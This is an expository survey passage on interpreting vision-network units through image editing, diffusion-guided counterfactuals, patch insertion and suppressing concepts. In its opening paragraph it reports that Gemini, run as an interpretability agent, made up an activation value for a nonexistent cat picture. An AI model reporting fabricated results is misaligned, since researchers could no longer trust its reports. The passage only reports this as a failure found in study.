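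MAIA depends on a proprietary model, which makes it expensive to run and hard to reproduce. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4V with the open model LLaVA-Next and with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising hypotheses. Gemini also sometimes made up results. After an experiment with a picture of a dog standing on grass, it reported an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat.

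OpenMAIA (2025), by Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, is a version of MAIA built on open-source models. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe both systems as multimodal language models with tools for selecting top images, generating new ones and editing them. They criticise both as large workflows whose steps are hard to interpret. Their own method, LINE, finds labels without an image editor, and they used one only to check the finished labels.

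*AnyBottle* gives its MAIA-style agent a function that edits existing images, so the agent can edit the unit's top photographs. After 25 rounds, the system tells the agent to conclude.

Agents can also fail before they edit any image. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to compare methods for describing units, ran MAIA with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V. In the first run, MAIA produced no description for about 10 units of a ResNet-50 and about 20 of a vision transformer, and it had to be restarted for those units. An average over only the described units would leave out these failures.

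Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, apply the same approach to the output of a whole model. Their agent, SAIA, looks for visual attributes that change a classifier's or detector's score for a given object. SAIA could use a hidden unit's activation instead of that score, but their benchmark tests whole models, so their results don't show how well it would describe units.

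SAIA proposes attributes and tests them, partly by editing images, for example by changing the colour of a suit. It then checks its conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures, one that should score high and one that should score low. Both sets contain the object, but only the first contains the attribute. An image generator draws the pictures, and the model under test scores them. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA goes back to testing hypotheses. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

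In one example, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. It then tested new images and found that the highest scores came from those with a child playing with the bear, so it revised its conclusion. Classroom images generated from scratch often include children, whereas an edit pair could keep the classroom constant and remove only the child. However, images generated from scratch vary in many ways, so they can test whether a conclusion holds beyond a few edited pictures.

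SAIA has a better-counted evaluation than the experiments on individual edits. Li and colleagues built 130 models with a known dependence, covering 18 types such as colour, background and demographic cues. A simulated bird detector that depends on beaches works as follows:

- If there is no bird, the score is a low random number.
- If there is a bird on a beach, the score is the ordinary detector's score.
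- If there is a bird somewhere else, the score is the ordinary detector's score multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1.

For example, if the detector's score is 0.9 and α is 0.3, replacing the beach with a forest should lower the score to 0.27. Li and colleagues report that self-reflection improved SAIA's conclusions and that SAIA outperformed versions without it. In real models, SAIA found that a CLIP network used classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 used crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. These results reflect the performance of the whole agent, including its generated images, and don't measure how reliable its edits were.

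### LINE's removal experiment

Zaigrajew and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places and picked a random subset of units from its last pooling layer. For each unit, they chose validation photographs strongly associated with its label and gave the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 an instruction naming that label, such as "Remove the volcano from the image". They then compared the unit's activations before and after the edit.

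A small unintended change in the background is unlikely to explain why the activations of the volcano and steam-train units fell to near zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of a unit labeled "barometer". But removals alone can't show that "volcano" is the right level of description.

MAIA's instructions forbid this kind of wording, but it often worked with the newer editor, though not reliably. The concept remained in two of the photographs for unit 168 and one for unit 1099. For unit 489, the editor removed the concept but also altered other parts of the scene. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that someone has to inspect the edits by hand. They also point out that when an activation fails to fall, the cause could be an incorrect label or an artifact of the edit.

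A drop in activation caused by a change in resolution is easier to miss because the edited picture looks fine. The editor sometimes returned an image at a different size from the original. A convolutional filter covers a fixed number of pixels, so the same volcano at another scale produces a different pattern of responses. Resizing also blurs fine texture, and if the proportions changed, a standard centre crop may cut off a different part of the scene. Resizing the original to the editor's output size and using that copy as the starting point fixes this. A control edit by the same tool also reveals the effect if it comes back at the same size.

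The removal experiment covers only a handful of units, and Zaigrajew and colleagues present the pairs as examples, without an overall success rate or control edits. For unit 489, activation fell in five of six photographs, which is weak evidence. If edits were equally likely to raise or lower activation, it would still fall in at least five of six photographs about 11% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because photographs that activate a unit strongly tend to lose activation under any edit.

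The quantitative results in this area therefore don't include a direct count of successful removals. LINE's benchmark scores come from images generated from scratch, and MAIA's human judgements cover finished descriptions. The closest figure is the share of edits that passed the filters in *Counterfactual Tests*, which measured a whole model's answers rather than a single unit's response.

MAIA's 85 artificial units could be used to test how often an editor fails to remove a concept, because each unit's concept is known. A researcher could take ten pictures for each unit, instruct an editor to remove the concept, and count how many of the 850 activations stay high. A high activation would mean that the editor had left the concept in place or that the detector had made a mistake, and a person could look at the picture to see which. Repeating the test with "replace" instead of "remove" would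 also show whether MAIA's advice about wording still holds for current editors.

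## Diffusion edits steered by the unit itself

MAIA and LINE start with a concept in words, then edit images to test whether it changes the unit's activation. In the reverse procedure, an optimiser changes a real photograph in small steps to raise or lower the unit's activation, and a person then looks at what changed. If more sand appears whenever the activation rises, the hypothesis is that the unit responds to sand, even if nobody had thought of sand before.

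Changing pixels directly works badly because many tiny changes can add up to a high activation without forming anything a person would recognise. Most methods therefore adjust the inputs to an image generator, which produces a realistic picture from them.

### How DiG-IN edits a photograph

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, call such edits neuron counterfactuals. They use Stable Diffusion with a denoising process that adds no new randomness after the start. Each step turns the latent zₜ into a slightly cleaner one:

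ẑ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε

Here ε is the noise the model predicts, αₜ sets how much of the picture remains at step t, and ẑ is the current estimate of the finished latent. Each step removes all the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount back.

The finished picture therefore depends only on the starting noise, the encoded prompt and the null text, which is the encoding of an empty prompt that the model uses for guidance. A computer can calculate how a small change to any of these would alter the unit's activation on the finished picture. The edit takes five steps:

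1. A vision-language model captions the photograph, for example "an image of a koala hanging on a tree".
2. The program runs the denoising process backwards, from the photograph to the noise that would produce it. This reversal is only approximate, and running the process forwards again often gives a different picture.
3. A correction called null-text inversion adjusts the null text at every step until the process reproduces the photograph closely.
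4. The program finds the object by checking which parts of the picture the class name in the caption influences most. It passes five points from that area to a segmentation model, which outlines the object.
5. An optimiser adjusts the noise, the prompt encoding and the null text over 20 rounds. In each round it generates the whole picture again and measures the activation.

In the last step, the optimiser maximises

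a(x′) − w₁ · ‖S_z ⊙ (z₀ − E(x))‖² − w₂ · ‖S ⊙ (x′ − x)‖²

where x is the photograph, x′ the edited picture, z₀ the edited picture's latent and E(x) the photograph's latent. The mask S is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, S_z is the same mask on the latent grid, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly the two penalties count. Changing the koala costs something, but changing the tree is free. To lower the activation, the program puts a minus sign in front of a(x′).

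The mask limits what the edit can reveal. Augustin and colleagues protect the object because they are studying units that may respond to the background. If the same mask were used to edit a portrait for a bow-tie unit, it might protect both the man and his bow tie, so the optimiser could raise the activation only by changing the wall behind him.

### Sand, dry grass and water

An earlier study had labelled some ResNet-50 units "spurious" for a class, meaning that they respond to something that often appears with the object. Edits that raised the activation of one such unit, linked to the class "fiddler crab", enhanced the sand around the crab, and edits that lowered it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for a unit linked to "prairie chicken". The animals changed very little, but Augustin and colleagues report that the classifier's confidence in the class changed dramatically.

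This is good evidence that the classifier uses the background, but weaker evidence about this one unit, since the class score combines many units.

All of these pictures still contained the animal. A harder test edited photographs of other classes to raise a weighted combination of unit activations linked to "great white shark". The edits changed the water surface, and the classifier labeled the images "great white shark" although a fireboat or an alligator was still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

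Augustin and colleagues also used a heatmap of each position's contribution to measure where the activation came from in the edited pictures. Between 77% and 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object for four units labelled as spurious, compared with 31% to 50% for four units labelled as responding to the object. The lower figures are probably inflated, because the penalty lets the optimiser change little besides the background. Eight units are too few to show how often the method agrees with the labels.

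The same optimiser can start from a generated picture instead of a photograph. In another classifier, Augustin and colleagues found four units that responded to water, but each responded strongly only to its own kind of water. Pictures generated from the word "water" activated two of them only weakly, while the optimised pictures activated them more than any training photograph did. The method finds one concept per unit, so a unit that responds to both foam and snow might be labelled with only one of them.

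### Editing through shared units

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes edits made through units inside the generator. The method first finds units in a GAN and in a vision model that respond alike. The GAN generates 1,600 images, the vision model processes them, and the method calculates the correlation between every pair of activation maps across all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches, which typically leaves about 50 shared concepts per dataset.

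To remove a concept, a person picks the matching unit in the generator and sets every value in that unit's map to the map's minimum. An optimiser then adjusts the generator's input until the generator produces that map by itself. Editing one or two maps emptied a beer glass, weakened a fountain's jet and cleared food from a plate. Raising the values instead added a tongue to a dog.

The optimiser here never uses the vision model, so it can't exploit that model's weaknesses. If the activation of the vision model's unit also falls when the beer disappears, that is a real result, whereas in DiG-IN the optimiser was aiming for that fall. But the match between the two units is only a correlation. On a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, the "tongue" units in both models were active where the tongue would normally be.

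GANs are also bad at reproducing real photographs. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the best reconstruction had a PSNR of 15.4 decibels, a typical error of about 43 brightness levels out of 255. A researcher would have to compare the edited picture with the reconstruction, not the photograph, to avoid mixing this error with the edit. The method failed on diffusion models, possibly because the noisy picture at each step influences the result more than any single unit does.

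### Raising and lowering predicted brain responses

García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *BrainACTIV*, edit photographs to change the response of a region of the human visual cortex. They used recordings from eight people, who had each seen about 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner. For each region, they fitted a linear model that predicts the average response from the photograph's CLIP embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP computes for it:

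predicted response = w · (embedding / its length) + b

Moving along the weights w in CLIP's space raises the prediction fastest, and moving along −w lowers it. BrainACTIV rotates the photograph's embedding part of the way towards one of these directions and uses the result as an image prompt for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion starts from the photograph with noise added, which preserves much of its layout. The method avoids a separate optimisation for each picture.

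García Cerdas and colleagues chose photographs with a response near the region's average, which avoids the drop in response that strongly activating images show under almost any edit. They also measured the result with two other prediction models that don't use CLIP, so an edit that changed only the original model's prediction would probably not have counted. The predicted response rose and fell as intended in all six regions. The edited pictures stayed fairly close to the originals, with a perceptual difference of 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.55 for random pairs of photographs.

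Edits that raised the response of the fusiform face area added faces, and those that raised the response of a body-selective region added body parts, as earlier research would predict. Edits that lowered the response of the retrosplenial cortex, which is involved in navigation, added food. García Cerdas and colleagues know of no earlier report of this, so it is a new hypothesis.

Lowering a response seems to be harder than raising it. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran BrainACTIV from pure noise, without the original layout. In four of the seven regions they tested, edits meant to lower the predicted response raised it. They argue that the pictures a region responds to least aren't simply the opposite of those it prefers. Their own method learns separate targets for raising and lowering, and it lowered the response in all seven regions. All these responses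 were simulated, not measured in new scans.

Zhao and colleagues also tested units in artificial networks. One unit in SimCLR, a network trained without labels, responded most strongly to images of green plants and insects, and the edits added more of both. Edits for a vision transformer unit also raised its activation, but the concept in the images remained ambiguous.

### Patterns that people can't see

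An optimiser may find an adversarial pattern, which activates the unit for reasons specific to that network's weights. Such a pattern reveals little about what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with an earlier method that optimises the pixels. The earlier method reached higher activations, but its pictures showed mostly artificial patterns and mostly lowered the classifier's confidence in the class.

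A diffusion model removes many of these patterns because it has learned to produce natural pictures. DiG-IN also averages the activation over random crops with added noise, so a pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel has little effect on the average.

These defences can still fail. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested four diffusion-based methods that edit pictures to flip a classifier's answer. The classifier was trained to detect smiles in photographs where a small copyright tag often appeared with a smile. They made a copy of the classifier by training a new network, with different starting weights, to give the same answers. An edit that flips the classifier but not the copy probably exploits a quirk of the original weights.

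| Method | Edits that flipped the classifier | Share of those that also flipped the copy |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% |

DiME changed the classifier's answer in most pictures, but only about 11% of all its attempts also changed the copy's answer. On the same task without the tag, DiME, FastDiME and ACE did much better, with 78% to 98% of their flips also changing the copy's answer, while SCE did slightly worse, at 92.6%. SCE, Bender and colleagues' method, follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer small quirks to exploit. On a simple synthetic dataset, 96% of SCE's flips carried over, but only 41% did when Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model.

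These figures are for classifier outputs. For a hidden unit, a researcher could train a second network to predict the unit's activation on ordinary photographs. If an edit raises the real activation from 3 to 9 and the prediction only from 3 to 3.5, the edit is probably adversarial. The check can miss an adversarial edit that exploits a weakness common to both networks and so raises both values.

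### What the generator can draw

The edited picture can only contain what the generator can draw. In one failed edit meant to change a classifier's answer, DiG-IN was supposed to produce a Clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion doesn't associate that word with dogs and drew a person, and the optimiser couldn't correct this. Similarly, the method might never produce a clear picture for a unit that responds to a rare medical instrument. The optimiser would instead find the nearest thing the generator can draw, such as a shiny metal tool, and the researcher might name the unit after that.

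The generator may also add things that usually appear with a concept, such as a dinner jacket with a bow tie, and the picture alone doesn't show which one raised the activation. Something similar may have happened in BrainACTIV, where edits to raise the response of a word-selective brain region added tools and food as well as text. García Cerdas and colleagues suggest that the region may prefer text on small objects, and warn that their method can produce pictures of food when a region prefers small things.

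### What makes an edit good

Augustin and colleagues require that an edit meant to change a classifier's answer produce the new answer, look realistic, and differ as little as possible from the original image. A hidden unit outputs an activation instead of a class, so the researcher has to set a target in advance, such as lowering the activation to its median on ordinary photographs.

Bender and colleagues disagree with the last requirement. If a face is almost on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the answer may be a faint mix of unrelated pixels. A clear change to the mouth is larger but much easier to understand. They therefore measure sparsity, which is high when one attribute changes and the others stay the same:

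sparsity = 1 − (mean change of the other attributes) / (largest change)

If the mouth changes by 0.8 and three other attributes by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the mean change in the other three is 0.067 and the sparsity is 1 − 0.067/0.8, or about 0.92. A second measure, diversity, is high when two edits of the same photograph change different things. On a classifier for blond hair, SCE scored 75.5% for diversity and the next best method 51.9%. SCE's edits showed that the classifier responded both to hair colour and to whether the face looked male or female, one of which a single edit could have missed.

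DiDAE, the method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), makes sparse edits by changing only one feature. It encodes the photograph with a vision model and describes the encoding as a combination of learned features. It then sets one of them to the lowest or highest value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model draws the new picture. To keep the rest of the photograph, DiDAE usually stores the noise from every denoising step, so that it reproduces the photograph exactly when no feature is changed. It needs no gradients and was up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

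DiDAE counts an edit as a "verified flip" only if the real classifier changes its answer and the vision model's encoding of the edited picture shows that the intended feature moved in the right direction. On a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the dominant feature in the photographs was "trains", which doesn't explain the decision. Ranking features by verified flips instead highlighted one labelled "tracks", which had 40. The edited pictures showed that this label was wrong, because the feature responded to a central view down a receding track rather than to rails in general.

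Scores for such edits depend heavily on the evaluation. One measure is the share of a flawed classifier's errors that disappear when the edits are used to repair it. On a synthetic dataset of squares, DiME scored 9% in the 2025 study and 69% in the 2026 one. According to the 2026 study, a meaningless edit can score well on measures such as sparsity if it happens to fool all the models involved.

### Testing the hypothesis with a separate edit

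When an optimiser edits an image to raise a unit's activation, the evidence for what the unit responds to is in how the image changed. The rise in activation doesn't support any hypothesis, because it was the goal. A person has to interpret the changes, and when several things change at once, people tend to notice the one that is easiest to name. The next step is to write down the hypothesis, for example "responds to sand", and test it with edits made without access to the unit.

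These edits need new photographs and a different generator. The optimiser may have found a change that works only on the original photographs, and the same generator could add the same accompanying features or artefacts to both sets. A researcher could use an instruction-based editor to replace the sand around other crabs with grey pebbles, add sand to photographs without crabs, and make control edits.

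In an invented example, DiG-IN raises a unit's activation from 2.0 to 8.0 on five crab photographs, and all five gain bright sand. An image editor then adds sand to 20 other photographs. If this raises the activation by 4.0 on average, and control edits raise it by only 0.2, the result supports the hypothesis that the unit responds to sand. If adding sand raises the activation by only 0.3, sand alone probably did not cause the original increase. The unit may instead respond to the colour of the ground, to sand only when a crab is on it, or to an adversarial pattern.

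*Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026) reports a similar check on brain regions. Twelve new people in a scanner viewed images optimised for particular regions by BrainDiVE, which is similar to BrainACTIV but generates pictures from scratch. The targeted regions responded strongly, and more selectively for the expected categories than they did to natural images. The optimised images also exaggerated certain simple image statistics, so a category name may not fully describe what the regions respond to. Separating the effects of category and image statistics would take pictures in which the category changes and those statistics stay the same.

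## Inserting patches and objects, and units that respond to absence

Inserting a concept, such as adding sand to photographs without crabs, can show whether the concept activates a unit outside its usual surroundings. Removals leave this open. If a unit's activation falls when a dog is removed from a park, the dog alone may be enough to activate the unit, or the unit may respond only to the dog and the grass together. If adding the dog to a scene that doesn't activate the unit raises the activation, the dog can activate the unit without the surroundings it had in the unit's top images. MAIA ran this kind of test when it put antelope horns on a horse.

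An insertion that doesn't raise the unit's activation is harder to interpret. The dog may be too small or in the wrong place, or it may cover something the unit responds to. Some concepts also lower a unit's activation, so the unit responds most strongly when they are absent.

### Place and size

*Letting the neural code speak* measures how much an inserted feature's position matters, and how misleading a search for the best position can be. Its image generator drew the features that excite a neuron, but often at the wrong place, size or angle, so a program tried many shifts, scales and rotations of each image and kept the one with the highest predicted response. After this search, the images drove 96.1% of 205 neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. The same search on random images drove 8.8% of the neurons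 above that level. It also drove 33.2% of the neurons above the 90th percentile, a level that a single random image would exceed only 10% of the time.

A researcher who slides a bow tie across a portrait and reports the highest activation therefore has to do the same with a control object. Suppose the highest activation over 50 positions is 4.0 for the bow tie and 1.5 for a brooch of the same size, and the unedited portrait gives 0.5. The fair baseline for the bow tie's 4.0 is the brooch's 1.5, not the unedited portrait's 0.5.

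A larger pasted patch shows the network more of the concept but also damages more of the scene. Hesse and colleagues pasted square patches into photographs that already activated a channel of VGG19 strongly, with an average activation of 2.98. Patches that activate the channel raised this average to 3.39 when they were 32 pixels wide, 3.88 at 48 pixels and 4.38 at 64 pixels. Random patches of the same sizes lowered it to 2.84, 2.68 and 2.41.

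### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed how far that damage can spread. They copied objects from some MS-COCO photographs, taking only the object's own pixels, and pasted them into others. They moved each object across the picture in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand versions of a typical photograph, and ran object detectors on the results. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object, so these experiments measured the outputs of whole models.

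In one living-room image, a leading detector missed the pasted elephant at many positions and called it a chair at another. Its output also changed for objects that the elephant didn't touch. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

To separate the effect of covering things up from other effects, they counted how often the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects in 29 photographs. A placement counted as disturbed if the detection boxes from before and after pasting no longer matched well enough. The table gives the share of disturbed placements under a loose and a strict matching standard.

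| Placements counted | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the disturbance came from placements where the object hid something, though objects that hid nothing sometimes changed the detections too. Researchers testing a unit should therefore insert objects over empty wall or sky where possible, and note what each object covers.

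Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several reasons. Pasting leaves abrupt edges that photographs rarely contain. The training images may also never have shown an elephant near books. Odd combinations can't be the whole explanation, though, because detectors also made mistakes when an object was copied elsewhere in its own photograph. For example, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote".

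Some of the long-range effects may come from the way detectors discard a box if it overlaps a more confident one, so hiding one object can bring back a discarded box. Hidden units don't have this step, but their wide receptive fields, another suggested cause, let in pixels that don't belong to the object.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this with a partly hidden cat that a detector labeled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged. Blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box as well changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Similarly, a bow-tie unit's response to a pasted tie depends partly on the scene, so a test needs more than one scene.

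### Patches, cut-outs and generated objects

A pasted patch is a rectangle copied from another photograph. It contains real pixels and changes nothing outside the rectangle, but it includes background from the other photograph, such as the grass around a dog's snout. It also has hard edges, like a blanked-out square. A cut-out object, like the elephant, is pasted without its background, but it still has a hard outline, and usually the wrong lighting and no shadow.

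A generated insertion looks the most natural, but the researcher has less control over it, and the editor may add a collar along with the bow tie. A pasted cut-out adds only the bow tie, but its hard outline may activate the unit. Because the two methods have different flaws, a unit that responds to both is much more likely to be responding to the bow tie itself.

Each insertion method needs a control in which a different object is inserted the same way. If the bow tie is a pasted cut-out, the control could be a cut-out brooch of about the same size in the same place. If an image editor generated the bow tie, the same editor could add the brooch.

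### Words as insertions

Insertions can also reveal that a unit responds to more than an object's appearance. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". CLIP learned from pictures paired with text from the internet, and it learned to read some of the words in the pictures.

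Goh and colleagues then put handwritten labels with the wrong words on everyday objects, which often changed how CLIP classified them. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. To measure how often this works, they wrote a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On a photograph of a chihuahua, writing "pizza" eight times raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%.

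| Inserted text | Target class | Pixels changed | Photographs reclassified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These are class predictions, but Goh and colleagues found three of the four attack texts, those for "waste container", "Siamese cat" and "piggy bank", by searching for units that seemed sensitive to particular words. OpenAI, where they worked, describes unit 1330 as a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

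Someone who tested this unit only by pasting in piggy banks would see its activation rise and might label it "piggy banks". Pasting in dollar signs shows that this label is too narrow. Writing on a pasted object can also cause a false result, since a bottle with writing on it adds both an object and words. For a network trained with text, it helps to insert the object with its writing blurred and, separately, the word without the object, using an unrelated word in the same font and position as a control.

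### When the concept lowers the activation

Hesse and colleagues study units for which an insertion has the opposite effect. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an image x, if

a(x with the concept) < a(x without the concept)

Inserting the concept then lowers the unit's activation, and removing the concept raises it. A claim that a unit encodes an absence applies to a particular image. A unit may encode the absence of a spaniel's snout in photographs of setters but show no sign of doing so in photographs of cars.

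A network can build such a unit from two parts, a negative weight from an earlier unit that responds to the concept and a source of positive activation:

a = w₁ · p − w₂ · q

Here p is the activation of an earlier unit that responds to, say, a setter's coat, and q is the activation of another that responds to a spaniel's snout. Suppose w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 1.5. On a photograph of a setter, p is 3 and q is 0, so the unit's activation is 3. Pasting in a spaniel's snout raises q to 2, which lowers the unit's activation to 0. On a photograph of a car, p and q are both 0, so pasting in the snout lowers the unit's activation from 0 to −3. After a ReLU, the activation on the car photograph is 0 with or without the snout.

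The positive source can be another concept, a constant added to the sum, or an average over the layer below. If a layer rescales its activations to a fixed total, a unit can encode an absence without a negative weight, because its activation shrinks when the others grow.

Motion-sensitive neurons in fruit flies seem to work in much the same way. The Hassenstein–Reichardt model of these neurons subtracts signals for leftward motion from signals for rightward motion. An approaching predator creates motion in several directions at once, so the fly doesn't mistake it for something moving to the right.

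To test whether adding a concept lowers a unit's activation, the researcher therefore needs to start with scenes that activate the unit, because otherwise there is little to suppress. An ordinary insertion tests whether the concept raises the activation, so it starts with scenes that don't activate the unit.

Encoded absences also complicate edits that replace one concept with another. Hesse and colleagues point out that a swap deletes one concept and inserts another, so either could have caused a change in activation. If a unit's activation falls when a long necktie replaces a bow tie, the cause may be the loss of the bow tie or suppression by the necktie. To test these separately, one can replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, or add a necktie elsewhere in the picture while keeping the bow tie.

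### One green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could inspect every weight. Each 32-by-32-pixel image contained 8 to 12 coloured pixels that weren't green, and half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had to tell whether an image had a green pixel. It had two convolutional layers with two channels each, followed by an average over all positions.

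The output for "no green pixel" was positive when the green pixel was missing and negative when it was there. This was because the output had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue pixels, and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. The negative path was strong enough for a single green pixel to outweigh all the other pixels.

A standard way to explain this output is to mark the pixels that contributed most to it. This method highlighted only the red and blue pixels, although they were equally common in both classes. Inserting a green pixel lowers the output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average, which directly shows the green pixel's role.

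The same experiment showed that a concept can suppress an output without being informative about the class. The output for "green pixel" had learned to respond negatively to the other colours, although they carried no information about the class. This happened because the two outputs had learned mirror-image weights.

### Pasting patches into the top 100 images

The main experiment used three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 validation images that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch, about 4.6% of the picture, into a random corner of each image. To find patches that suppress the unit, they slid a window over images and kept the eight patches with the lowest activations. They also pasted in random patches and the patches that activated the unit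 most.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, inserting the least activating patches lowered the average activation by 2.04, and inserting random patches lowered it by 0.30. The difference, 1.74, is a better estimate of how much the concepts in the patches suppress activation, because any patch covers a corner of the image and adds hard edges, and top images tend to lose activation under almost any edit.

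In ResNet-50, random patches account for 0.02 of the 0.15 fall. In the transformer they account for 0.04 of the 0.10 fall, so without this comparison the suppression would look much larger than it is. The transformer's numbers come from the lowest value among its patch vectors, which may be why the most activating patches didn't raise them.

An older method by Mu and Andreas describes units with logical phrases that can include "not", such as "water but not blue". The "not" means that the concept and the unit's active regions don't overlap in the images, which doesn't imply that the concept suppresses the unit. In the same comparison, Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the negated concepts. On the VGG19 channels that had such a concept, the average activation was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 for random patches on those channels.

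The suppression also occurred in earlier layers of ResNet-50, though it was weaker in the middle ones. In the first block of layers, the average was 0.07 with random patches and 0.02 with the least activating patches. In the second block, the averages were 0.45 and 0.38.

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This follows from their definition, but the definition is easy to satisfy, because they searched a large set of images for whatever lowered each unit's activation most, and something will probably lower the activation of any unit with negative weights. The result doesn't mean that a single nameable concept suppresses each unit.

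For some units, the patches did have a pattern. In a ResNet-50 channel that mattered for the class "Border Collie", the suppressing patches showed Leonbergers, another breed of dog. A channel like this could help the network tell similar breeds apart. But Hesse and colleagues chose three of the eight patches by hand for these examples. For two channels where they show all eight, the patches contained several different concepts.

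They also tested whether suppression changes the network's answers. For every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the channel that mattered most for the answer and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the border. The answer changed in 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that gap has little to do with absence, because a patch showing another animal is also evidence for that animal. When they let every unit's activation fall but not rise, the answer changed in 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

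### How close a pasted patch comes to the ideal edit

The definition of an encoded absence compares two images that differ in only one concept. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that nobody can make such a pair from a natural photograph, because whatever replaces the removed concept may be a new concept. They find suppressing patterns by minimising a unit's activation, but this method fits the definition only for the image it starts from, which is usually noise. They argue that the patterns matter more widely because they also suppress the unit when pasted into real photographs.

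To see how much the approximation matters, they compared pasted patches with edits that followed the process used to make the images, in two cases where they knew that process. In the green-pixel network, both kinds of edit lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11.

The other case was a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training images, every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch, like the stickers in some real medical photographs. Adding a patch to malignant images as it appeared in the training data lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting one in lowered it to −0.98. Pasting got the direction right but exaggerated the fall by more than a third. Both cases concern the outputs of whole models, and two cases can't show how large the error is for hidden units in general.

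The lesion network also shows why the direction matters. Hesse and colleagues trained a version with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still classified only 17% of malignant lesions correctly when the image contained a patch, compared with 88% when it didn't, because the patch continued to suppress the "malignant" output. Adding a penalty for that suppression raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

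### Do suppressing concepts have names?

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, doubt that a unit's least activating images are meaningful by themselves. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an older classifier, these images looked like the most activating images with the colours reversed, and people could learn to predict them from the most activating ones. In later layers, the two sets seemed unrelated, and people could not learn to make this prediction. A ReLU also discards large negative activations, so the network is unlikely to have learned its negative weights in order to produce them.

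Hamblin and colleagues instead look for images that excite and suppress a unit at the same time, so that negative weights prevent a response that would otherwise occur. For a unit that responds to curves, such an image might contain one curve in the preferred direction and another elsewhere in the opposite direction. Hesse's group in effect made such images by pasting suppressing patches into top images.

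Negative weights may also just cancel interference between features, as Hamblin and colleagues explain. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition, so unrelated features overlap and slightly excite one another. A unit could therefore have a negative connection to snouts without encoding their absence in any useful sense. Inserting a snout measures the net effect, so if the weights only cancel interference, the activation should hardly change.

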